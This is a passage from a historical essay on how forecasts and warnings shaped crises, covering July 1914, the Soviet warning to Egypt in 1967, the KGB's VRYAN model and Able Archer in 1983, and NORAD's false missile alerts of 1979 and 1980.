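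Moltke had most of this right, although Russia ordered general mobilization sooner than his sequence implied. Unlike the software in the worked model, he allowed for the effect of each side's moves on the other. But he described the Austrian and German steps as forced and the Russian ones as a clever scheme, and he did not consider what would happen if Germany held Austria-Hungary back. A forecaster who treats his own side's moves as fixed can understand the loop and still keep it going. Moltke concluded that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day, and that Germany had to find out as soon as possible whether Russia and France were willing to fight.

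### Did mobilization drive the war?

Schelling thought that the machinery of mobilization was much to blame for the war in 1914. In a passage from *Arms and Influence*, reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation* (2026), he writes that railroads and army reserves together made a mechanism that was both hard and dangerous to stop once it had started. The steps a country took to prepare for war were the same ones it would take to launch one.

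Van Evera makes the more limited claim that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive". He puts much of the blame on what he calls the cult of the offensive, a belief across Europe that attackers had the advantage. If leaders had known how strong defenders would be, they could have let a rival mobilize two days ahead of them without much fear. He also thinks accounts of the war overstate the importance of Russia's rigid plans. Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, before it knew about the general one.

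The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military schedules forced governments into a war they had not chosen. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), he accepts that German generals pressed for action mainly because of what they were learning about Russian preparations, which fits the loop well. But he argues that the Russians knew their preparations might provoke Germany, and he takes their secrecy as proof. In his view, they accepted the risk because they had decided to stand by Serbia.

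Trachtenberg also argues that mobilization came close to producing a settlement. The Germans had kept backing Austria-Hungary because they thought the Russians were bluffing. When Bethmann heard on July 29 that Russia had ordered partial mobilization, he changed course, and at 3 a.m. the next day he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution. He wanted to compromise because of the same Russian measures that made Moltke want to mobilize. Trachtenberg largely agrees that Russia's general mobilization cut short a promising negotiation, but he adds that governments would have negotiated little if the danger of war had not frightened them.

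Others give the mobilizations even less weight. In the same collection, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to any negotiated outcome, so the order in which the powers mobilized is a distraction. *The New History of World War I and What It Means* likewise holds that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, that they expected it to be long and bloody, and that fear of their enemies moving first was not their reason for attacking.

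Some of what governments did is also hard to reconcile with a race to strike first. 1914-1918-Online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* points out that in the last days before the war, governments gave up some of the military advantage of a sudden attack to look like the defender. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, kept his troops ten kilometers behind the border, which he would hardly have done if he thought the first strike would decide the war.

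In another account, the most harmful forecast understated the danger. Zagare's *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe* uses a game-theoretic model of escalation to argue that general war broke out because Austria-Hungary and Germany expected Russia to stand aside. If so, more alarm in Berlin in early July might have helped. Bethmann's change of heart on July 29 supports this, since it came when he stopped believing Russia was bluffing.

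Fear of the other side's mobilization explains much of the haste of the final week, but not why so many governments were willing to risk a European war over Serbia. The reports of Russian preparations that alarmed Berlin were true, so this was not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's strict sense, which requires an initially false belief. Joffre's belief that Germany had been secretly mobilizing for a week fits that definition better, but France held back its full mobilization until Germany had issued its ultimatums.

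A forecast about the years ahead may have influenced Germany more than any forecast about the coming days. Russia was planning to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent and build railways toward the German border, and German generals believed that by about 1917 Germany could no longer win a war. Bethmann later admitted that the war had been "in a certain sense" a preventive one, and recalled the military's claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time. The historian Stephen Schuker objects, in his reply to Trachtenberg, that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Jervis, who introduces the exchange, thinks their fears were not unreasonable. The war began before anyone could find out whether those fears were right, and waiting twelve hours for another report would not have corrected such a long-range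 forecast.

### The Soviet warning of May 1967

The warning that reached Egypt in 1967 was false. Syria's Soviet-backed government was supporting guerrilla raids into Israel, and Israel was retaliating. On April 7 Israeli aircraft struck deeper into Syria than they ever had. On May 12 Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, threatened severe action if the raids did not stop.

The next day Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was massing around eleven brigades to attack Syria. Elbahtimy uses Egyptian records in *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War* to trace the warning through at least three channels. Anwar Sadat, then speaker of Egypt's parliament, heard it during a stop in Moscow, and Egypt's intelligence service and foreign ministry each received it in Cairo. All three reports came from the Soviet government, so the second and third added very little evidence, though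 they may have looked like confirmation.

The CIA's declassified study *Soviet Policy and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (1970) describes an intercepted message that carried the warning to Cairo. The message put the attack between May 17 and 21 and passed on Soviet advice that Egypt should be prepared but stay calm and avoid being drawn into fighting. According to the CIA, Israel did not reinforce its frontiers or mobilize its reserves until Egypt had begun its build-up.

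Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had signed a defense pact with Syria the previous November. On May 14 his military chief, Field Marshal Abd al-Hakim Amer, ordered the army to prepare for war, citing "reliable reports" of "huge Israeli troop concentrations" on Syria's borders (Jewish Virtual Library, *Egypt's Statement on Troop Movements into Sinai*, 1967). Columns of troops drove through Cairo on their way to the Sinai peninsula, which borders Israel.

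Amer's chief of staff, General Mohammed Fawzi, flew to Damascus the same day to check the report. Fawzi wrote in his memoirs that he found no evidence that Israel was massing troops, and that Syrian aerial photographs from May 12 and 13 showed the Israelis in their normal positions. Amer showed no reaction when Fawzi returned and told him this. Fawzi began to suspect that the Israeli brigades were not Amer's main reason for sending the army into Sinai.

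Egypt continued its deployment. A United Nations force had stood between Egypt and Israel since the war of 1956. On the night of May 16, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, its commander received a letter from Fawzi asking him to withdraw his troops from the observation posts along the border. Egyptian soldiers began to occupy the posts on May 18, and the next day the UN secretary-general, U Thant, agreed to withdraw the whole force. By May 22 Egyptian troops had replaced it at Sharm el-Sheikh, overlooking the Straits of Tiran, through which Israeli ships reached the Red Sea.

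That day Nasser announced that he was closing the straits to Israeli shipping. Eshkol repeated Israel's position that this would be an act of aggression. By May 26 Israel's forces were close to full mobilization, and its government warned that it would not wait indefinitely. Meanwhile, Nasser was settling his quarrels with the more conservative Arab states, and the CIA thought Israel feared this most. On the morning of June 5 Israel attacked and destroyed nearly all of Egypt's air force on the ground.

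### Why Egypt went on after the inspection

Nasser had reasons to deploy his army that did not depend on the eleven brigades. Other Arab governments had criticized him for staying quiet while Israel struck Syria in April, and Jordan had accused him of hiding behind the UN troops. He could answer both charges by publicly marching his army into Sinai. The CIA thought he might also have meant to deter Israel, and after Eshkol's threat he could have wanted that even if no attack was due that week. A report that the brigades were not there gave him no reason to turn back, and recalling the columns after they had driven through his capital would have been embarrassing. On May 22 he still called the Soviet information accurate.

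The closing of the straits is harder to explain as a precaution. Nasser's speeches suggested that he expected Israel to respond with force and believed Egypt was strong enough to win. The CIA doubted that he meant it, and thought he more likely expected a large political gain at modest risk because Israel would not attack. If the CIA was right, Egypt acted on two bad forecasts within ten days, first overestimating the risk of an Israeli attack and then underestimating it.

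### What did Moscow want?

The CIA considered several explanations for the warning. The Soviets may have expected an Israeli raid on Syria after Eshkol's speech and hoped that a firm Egyptian commitment would prevent it. They may have wanted to frighten the Syrians into restraining the guerrillas. Israel may have started the rumor so that Moscow would put pressure on Syria. The CIA thought the Soviets were more likely to have disbelieved or invented the story than to have made an honest mistake. In either case, it judged that they had wanted a much milder response from Nasser than they got.

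Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue instead that Moscow manipulated events to bring about a war. *America was adamant Israel was not to pre-empt*, an article in the London newspaper The JC, gives a version of this account in which the Soviet Union instigated an Egyptian attack and had landing forces ready to take part.

Elbahtimy finds little support for this in the Egyptian records. When Egypt's defense minister, Shams Badran, visited Moscow from May 25 to 28, Soviet generals told his delegation that it was the wrong time for a confrontation. Premier Alexei Kosygin said, "My view is that what you achieved is enough." The Soviets refused some of the weapons Egypt asked for and scheduled others for July and August, which suggests they weren't expecting a war in June. A Soviet diplomat, Vladimir Semyonov, privately begged the Egyptians not to start a war.

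This is good evidence of what the Soviets wanted by late May. It is weaker evidence of their aims on May 13, when they sent the warning, because they might have wanted a limited crisis and then become alarmed by its size. Kosygin also counted control of the straits among Egypt's successes, and the CIA found no sign that Moscow ever asked Nasser to reopen them. As the visitors left, the Soviet defense minister told Badran not to worry about the Americans, since Soviet forces were close enough to help. Egypt's ambassador in Moscow said after the war that Badran had misunderstood and reported a promise of help that the Soviets had never made.

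### How much the warning explains

The Soviets had given nearly the same warning twice before. In October 1966 they told Israel that it was massing troops to invade Syria, but a UN investigation did not support the charge. In February 1967 the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* printed a similar story. Egypt did not march either time, so the warning alone cannot explain what happened in May. By then the April air strikes had taken place, Eshkol had made his threat, and other Arab states had been taunting Egypt for months.

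Egypt was also bound by the defense pact it had signed with Syria about three weeks after the October alarm. The CIA thought the alarm may have encouraged the pact. If so, one false warning helped create the commitment that made a later one dangerous. This case does not fit Betts's argument that repeated false alarms make people less responsive, perhaps because the third alarm suited what Nasser already wanted to do.

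The warning mattered more in 1967 than any single forecast did in July 1914. It gave Nasser the occasion to mobilize and a public justification, and without it he might well have stayed out of Sinai that month. But it explains the first deployment much better than the war. Nasser closed the straits a week after Fawzi's return from Damascus, and Israel treated the closure, not the move into Sinai, as an act of aggression.

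The Soviets had predicted an Israeli invasion when Israel was not preparing one. By late May they were trying to persuade the Arabs that Israel was not going to attack, and the Israeli strike on June 5 took the Soviets completely by surprise. Israel's ground forces invaded Syria on June 9, more than three weeks after the date Nasser had given for the attack.

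## The Soviet computer model that looked for signs of nuclear attack

People made every forecast in the crises of 1914 and 1967, but in 1979 the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, began running a computer model meant to warn when the United States might be tempted to launch a surprise nuclear attack. Two years later the KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs that such an attack was coming. In November 1983, while Western headquarters held a paper exercise simulating nuclear war, Soviet crews in East Germany and Poland readied aircraft. This is the closest historical case to a forecasting system helping to cause a crisis. But only one side had such a model, and nobody has shown that its results changed a decision.

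Most public information about the model comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report that the US government released in 2015 with many passages blacked out. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The government blacked out who described the model to American intelligence, so outsiders cannot judge how much those people knew.

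### A score for the balance of power

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to track the balance of strength between the Soviet Union and the United States, as Western technology advanced and relations between the two countries grew more complicated. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the small committee that ran the country, that it could no longer assess the balance without a computer, and the Politburo approved the project. The program's name, VRYAN, came from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack".

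Soviet commanders of that generation remembered June 1941, when Germany invaded and caught their country unprepared. They also had newer reasons to fear a surprise attack. Soviet crews could launch most silo-based missiles within minutes, but no long-range bombers were ready for immediate takeoff, and most missile submarines were in port. American simulations later suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war aims required.

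About 200 KGB employees entered new data into VRYAN, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labor force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program weighed some 40,000 elements. The Board did not know what each one was, but reported that they reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so the specialists had to judge the danger of one from a war fought mainly with conventional weapons.

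The program reduced all this to one number. It gave the combined power of the United States a fixed value of 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model reportedly gave in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

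The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. Some KGB analysts had expected the score to rise as Soviet technology improved, but it fell.

VRYAN could not measure American leaders' intentions. Its analysts assumed that a decisively stronger United States might attack, so the program only had to calculate how much stronger the United States was. A bad year for the Soviet economy could lower the score, just as a new American missile could. Because the score was a ratio, it could also fall toward the threshold while Soviet strength stayed the same. An American gain of one eighth would have lowered it from 45 to 40.

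Some American gains were also responses to Soviet ones. The United States and its allies in NATO, the Western military alliance, planned to put new missiles in Europe to counter the Soviet SS-20s already aimed at them. If VRYAN counted those missiles as American strength, it treated a response to Soviet policy as evidence of growing danger. A's software had a similar flaw in the worked model because it did not account for A's own alert.

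It is unclear what would have happened if the score had fallen below 40. The KGB and the military would reportedly have told the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Board's report also contains a statement that the Soviet Union would have launched a preemptive attack within a few weeks. Censors removed the words before it, so readers cannot tell whether this was an actual plan, an informant's claim or a guess. The Board found no sign that the model was part of any military plan.

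The Board suspected that Soviet leaders found the model persuasive because almost all of them had trained as engineers. Others in the Soviet bloc were less impressed by computers. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, noted that American warning systems had reported flocks of geese as Soviet attacks, and thought his government should be just as skeptical of anything its own scientists built as of the American systems.

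Historians also disagree about how well the Soviet system worked. Simon Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that it was nowhere near operational in 1983. East German records describe a research project at a KGB institute, whose staff were still arguing about which signs of attack to include. They settled on a final list of 292 signs only in 1986. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told his East German counterparts that the central decisions had yet to be made.

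The program with 40,000 weighted elements and the list of 292 warning signs seem to be different things, so the KGB may have had a working model of the balance of power and a separate, unfinished system for sorting reports of attack preparations. Fischer (1997) gives this some support in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA. He writes that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program several years old to estimate world trends, and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, though his source is a 1995 newspaper article. If there was only one system, the Board's informants made it sound more finished than it was.

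### The order to look for signs of attack

The KGB's intelligence collection effort, Operation RYAN, began in 1981. Its name is VRYAN without the word for "surprise", and many writers use the two names interchangeably, which has caused much confusion. The VRYAN computer model compared the strength of two countries, while officers in Operation RYAN watched buildings, officials and bases for signs that one of those countries was about to attack.

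The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, found in Ukraine's KGB archive the speeches that launched the effort. In March and May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss American preparations for a nuclear strike. The KGB had never before made this kind of military intelligence its top priority. Andropov set up a special institute to plan the work and had it issue the first instructions by November, although its staff asked for more time. Some officers in the field thought the rush had produced badly chosen questions.

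In February 1983, with Andropov now leading the country, the KGB sent its stations in NATO countries a more detailed order that gave station chiefs seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. They were to find out where governments would evacuate their leaders, and to watch civil defense shelters, blood bank stocks and the activities of church leaders. The KGB warned them that an attack would probably be disguised as maneuvers or training, and estimated that it would come seven to ten days after a preliminary decision.

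Over the next few years the list grew longer and stranger. KGB officers were to look for:

- unusually full parking lots at government buildings, and officials leaving dinners and receptions all at once
- several former presidents arriving in Washington at the same time
- movements of gold, jewelry and rare paintings
- museums closing to move their collections to safety
- the mass slaughter of livestock

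Some items on the list were sensible, since a country about to fight a nuclear war might well disperse its missiles, give its troops protective suits and burn papers at its embassies. But others, such as full parking lots, blood drives and late nights at the office, are common in peacetime, so a report of one should barely have changed anyone's estimate of how likely an attack was.

### Reporting what Moscow asked for

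Stations had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. Much of what is known about this reporting comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. None of the London station's political officers believed that an American attack was imminent. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station was partly to blame because it had been sending alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

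In March 1984 the London station read in a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base west of London. It sent the story to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. The station also forwarded a story about a local campaign for blood donors, which headquarters praised as especially interesting.

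KGB reports usually left out their sources, so analysts in Moscow might not have known that an item came from a newspaper anyone in London could buy. They also received little context, because headquarters had asked about signs of war and so heard much less about what looked normal in Britain. Several stations answering the same questions could then seem to confirm one another, much as Egypt received the Soviet warning of 1967 through three channels. The Board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried.

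This cycle could continue without any American response, because Moscow was generating the evidence through its own questions. An officer in London could have broken it by writing that the blood drive meant nothing, but had little reason to do so when headquarters praised reports of such events.

The evidence for the cycle comes mostly from one station, and the best examples date from the spring of 1984, several months after the exercise that supposedly brought the world close to war. These examples show how the reporting system could mislead Moscow, but they cannot explain what Soviet commanders did in November 1983. The order to report is better documented, because Kryuchkov told the East Germans in October 1983 that some officers abroad had to report every two weeks.

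The United States also gave Moscow real grounds for alarm. Early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, American warships began sailing close to Soviet waters and sending aircraft toward Soviet airspace that turned back only at the last minute. According to a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, these operations "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". In the spring of 1983 some 40 American ships took part in a huge exercise in the Pacific, and navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island. Andropov responded by ordering his forces to shoot down any aircraft that crossed the border. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Kryuchkov maintained that the Soviets had been convinced it was a spy plane.

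### What happened during Able Archer

NATO held exercises across Western Europe every autumn. The last one in 1983, Able Archer, ran from November 7 to 11 and let headquarters staff practice the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responded with limited nuclear strikes, then launched an all-out attack when these failed to stop the advance.

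NATO staff held the Able Archer exercise every year, but in 1983 they tried new procedures for sending nuclear release orders. They also simulated moving NATO's forces through each stage of alert, whereas earlier exercises had begun at a high level. The exercise mainly involved sending messages, although some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Reagan, Vice President George Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not take part, to make clear it was only a rehearsal.

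Soviet planners had reason to be suspicious of exercises. Their own war plans assumed that NATO would turn a large training exercise into an attack, and in 1968 they had used Warsaw Pact exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The missile's range was 1,800 kilometers, too short to reach Moscow from there, but Soviet specialists had put it at 2,500 and calculated that the deployment would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes.

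According to the Board, the Soviet reaction was unprecedented for an exercise of this kind. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. From November 4 to 10, the air force suspended all flights except reconnaissance, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Some units kept aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock, with targets assigned. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than in earlier years. On November 8 or 9, Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on the raised alert at American bases and to check for signs of an impending attack.

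Viktor Yesin, who helped run the Soviet Union's medium-range missiles, later recalled that his forces had gone on "combat alert" and received news of the NATO exercise every six or eight hours. He was fairly certain that the chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, had been in the armed forces' protected command post at the height of the exercise. But Yesin's men never came close to launching their missiles. He remembered that he knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not rule out a real attack.

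At the time, Western intelligence detected only heightened readiness in some Soviet air units, and it did not learn how far the alert had spread until two weeks after the exercise ended. The suspension of flights looked normal because it coincided with the holiday for the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. The suspension had lasted nearly a week before anyone noticed fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, could not remember hearing anything about the exercise while he was in office.

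### Perroots's decision

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe, recommended that his commanders leave American readiness unchanged despite the Soviet alert. In terms of the worked model, the American response to Soviet alarm was zero, so the loop stopped.

If Perroots had advised raising the alert, American crews would have begun arming real aircraft in the middle of a nuclear exercise. KGB officers, who had just received orders to look for a raised alert at American bases, could then have truthfully reported one. Soviet commanders would have had much stronger, though still misleading, evidence of an attack than a newspaper story about blood donors.

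The Board called the recommendation fortunate but ill-informed. Perroots did not know about the KGB's orders or the growing fear of war in Moscow, because nobody had told commanders in the field what unusual Soviet behavior might mean. He acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". In January 1989, as he was retiring as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, he sent the Board and others a letter complaining that American intelligence had never taken the episode seriously enough. The Board began its study that year.

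Better information might not have made his decision easier. If he had learned only that Soviet crews were moving nuclear weapons to their aircraft, he might well have recommended an alert. He also needed to know that they probably feared an American attack, which was much harder to discover.

### The American estimates of 1984

In May 1984, six months after the exercise, US intelligence agencies produced their first formal estimate of whether the Soviets had been afraid. They strongly believed that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. They attributed the talk of war to propaganda meant to discredit Reagan and encourage protests in Europe against the new missiles. One of the officials responsible later said that the Soviets had just been "rattling their pots and pans". The agencies also reasoned that if Moscow had expected an attack, it would have alerted all its forces instead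 of a few air units. They repeated their conclusion in August in almost the same words.

This interpretation was reasonable, since the Soviets had obvious motives to exaggerate. But the analysts were much more certain than their evidence justified. They admitted they knew little about how the Politburo made decisions and had not studied in detail how the Soviets had viewed recent exercises. When they had no information about a unit's readiness, they assumed it had not changed. They also expected a frightened Soviet Union to put its whole force on alert, although American intelligence had not seen it do so since the Second World War. A government that feared provoking an attack might have prepared quietly, with only some of its units.

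Some people in Washington disagreed. In June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a memorandum from his warning staff listing signs of unusual Soviet preparations. The Soviets had stopped lending army trucks for the harvest, called up more reservists and converted tractor plants to build tanks. Casey pointed out that these measures were expensive, which suggested that the Soviets' fear was real. Reagan found the list "really scary".

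The Board later proposed that analysts writing such estimates set out each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it is, and then estimate the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Even if propaganda was the most likely explanation in 1984, treating real fear as propaganda could have led the United States into provocative exercises and possibly war. The Board thought the opposite mistake would have been much less dangerous. That is probably right, but that mistake would also have done some harm. Some American officials suspected that Britain's Foreign Office was using the scare to get Reagan to soften his language and delay the missiles. If the Soviets were bluffing, restraint would have given them what they wanted.

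### How near was war?

The Board concluded in 1990 that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried by Able Archer", though it found it hard to judge how worried they were. It thought at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt or respond to an attack launched under cover of the exercise. It wrote that the United States may have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

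The National Security Archive supports this view with Soviet documents. Eight days after the exercise, Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in the newspaper *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for aggression. An article in a confidential General Staff journal repeated the warning in February 1984. Ustinov's article may have been propaganda, so the journal article is stronger evidence, although its author attributed part of the judgment to Western observers.

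Miles thinks the danger is largely a myth. He names Vojtech Mastny, Mark Kramer and Gordon Barrass among the scholars who had already disputed that there was a near-disaster, and finds that those who use Warsaw Pact archives most are the most skeptical. East German military intelligence knew the outline of the exercise in advance and noted that its nuclear strikes did not reflect NATO's actual view of the situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet listeners monitored the channel NATO would use to order the release of nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognize a real order.

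The Politburo's records from that month support the same conclusion. At its first meeting after the exercise, it discussed domestic business. At the next, it discussed little foreign policy, though it did decide not to shoot down another stray foreign aircraft. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that Able Archer had never come to the Politburo's attention. In September, the General Staff had also quickly dismissed a false warning of American missiles, which Miles takes as a sign that it was not expecting an attack.

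The Archive responds that the Politburo's minutes are the wrong place to look for evidence of a scare, because Andropov was seriously ill and governed from his hospital bed, where he summoned advisers and generals. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits, and that most of the people who would have been at the bedside have denied there was a scare. Some of these denials are weaker evidence than they seem, because Soviet officers generally did not know the exercise as Able Archer. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior general, told an interviewer in 1990 that he did not remember the name, but he described Autumn Forge, the larger series that included it, as one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. He too said he had felt no immediate threat of war.

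Both sides cite the same conversation with Andropov. In July 1981 he told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one, and hoped to win by gaining enough superiority to declare checkmate. Miles quotes this to show that Andropov understood American caution. The National Security Archive also quotes it, but includes Andropov's next remark, "Maybe I am wrong."

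They also disagree about when the alert ended. Miles says it ended on November 9, the day the script reached the use of nuclear weapons, and argues that commanders who feared a disguised attack would have been unlikely to relax then. The Board says flights were suspended until November 10 and the alert was over by November 11, which would mean that Soviet forces waited to stand down until the exercise was almost finished. Miles relies partly on an article by Barrass that gave the exercise's start date as November 2, an error corrected in a letter reprinted in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017). The KGB's archives might help to settle the matter, but they have never been generally open to scholars.

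The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. The Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, and Miles accepts that some units went on alert and that Soviet leaders worried about an accidental war. Most likely, Soviet leaders feared where American policy was heading, and some commanders took precautions against an attack they did not really expect.

### Whether the score changed any decision

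Even if the fear was genuine, VRYAN may have contributed little to it. The Board could not determine how much the model influenced the Politburo, and found no evidence that the Politburo had based contingency plans on the model's scores. In 1988 American analysts said only that the results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

Of all Soviet decisions, the model is most likely to have influenced the launch of Operation RYAN. According to Fischer, the KGB's computer produced a gloomy estimate in early 1981, and Andropov ordered the operation within months. Fischer compares the estimate to a long-range weather forecast and the Politburo's response to a full-scale hurricane alert. But he also writes that it is unclear what prompted the Soviet alert. Gordievsky, who had no firsthand knowledge of its origins, blamed a mixture of Reagan's rhetoric and Soviet paranoia. American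 naval and air operations near the Soviet border are another possible cause.

Soviet leaders' fear did not depend on the computer. They already believed that a much stronger United States might attack, and the KGB built that belief into the model. When the score fell, they may have seen only their existing belief expressed as a number. Nobody can now say whether they would have acted differently without the model.

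The end of the scare also suggests that the model did not determine how seriously the KGB took the threat. The score reportedly stood at 45 in 1984, and there is no public evidence that it recovered. Yet by early 1985 the KGB had largely stopped taking the threat of a surprise attack seriously. When the acting head of the London station visited Moscow that January and tried to discuss the reporting requirement, a senior friend answered with a swear word. By then the expected attack had not come, Ogarkov had lost his post and Ustinov had died.

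The KGB kept collecting the reports anyway. In 1989 it still ranked watching for signs of a surprise nuclear attack third among its priorities, and the project ended only in late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union dissolved.

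## False missile warnings from 1979 to 1995

Early-warning systems have a narrower task than the KGB's computer model did, because they only have to detect missiles already in flight. Between 1979 and 1995, American and Russian systems gave four well-known false warnings of attack. People recognized the error each time, but in two cases American aircraft had already taken off.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars picked up the missile itself minutes later. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, analyzed the data and sent its results to the Pentagon, a backup post in Maryland and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. When the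 data were ambiguous, duty officers discussed them in a conference call. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine calls and 78 about possible threats to North America. A more serious call, the threat assessment conference, brought in officers as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The highest-level call, which nobody had ever convened, included the president.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. It appeals to governments that keep missiles in fixed silos, because they may lose those missiles if they wait. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, points out that submarines at sea are not vulnerable in the same way, so governments face no such pressure to launch submarine missiles early.

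A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a submarine near the coast takes less. Detecting the attack, assessing it and sending launch orders use up much of that time. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) puts the time left for the president to decide at three to seven minutes. A government that intends to launch on warning has to decide before the missiles would land, while one willing to absorb the first explosions can wait and will know within half an hour if the alarm was false.

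According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Soviet missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order in normal peacetime conditions. If an alarm looked genuine, the leaders could send a "preliminary command" that made a launch possible, but the General Staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Soviet planners accepted that waiting would mean heavy losses. According to an estimate in one document, only 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but they could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

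American planners adopted an option to launch under attack in the late 1970s. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought this weakened earlier safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was in progress. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has also allowed nuclear use when Russia has reliable data on a missile launch. Podvig suspects that Russian procedures have changed less than the doctrine suggests, but he says a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

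### A simulated attack at NORAD, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD and the other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from attack simulation software that technicians had been testing on a NORAD computer. NORAD could not later reproduce how it reached the live display. Officials had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for one.

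Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, told the best-known story about that night. William Odom, a military assistant, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night to report 250 Soviet missiles, and called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute from calling President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so one of the accounts must have the time wrong.

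Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president. Forden adds that Minuteman launch crews received a preliminary warning. But *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded a report in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces.

NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, which exposed the error. Brown reported that officers noticed such contradictions within 60 seconds and ruled out an attack in less than six minutes. The National Security Archive later published a less reassuring account, in which the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under way. Brown was defending his own department's system, so his version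 deserves some caution.

The Soviets knew about the false alert by the time American newspapers reported it. On November 14 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, who advised the State Department on Soviet affairs, thought the reply insulting and said the complacency about false alerts disturbed him.

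### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a failing chip that cost 46 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of what their equipment was sending.

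*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of June 3 from declassified documents, which differ on some details.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2:27 | Bomber crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
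| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a conference call |
| 2:49 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
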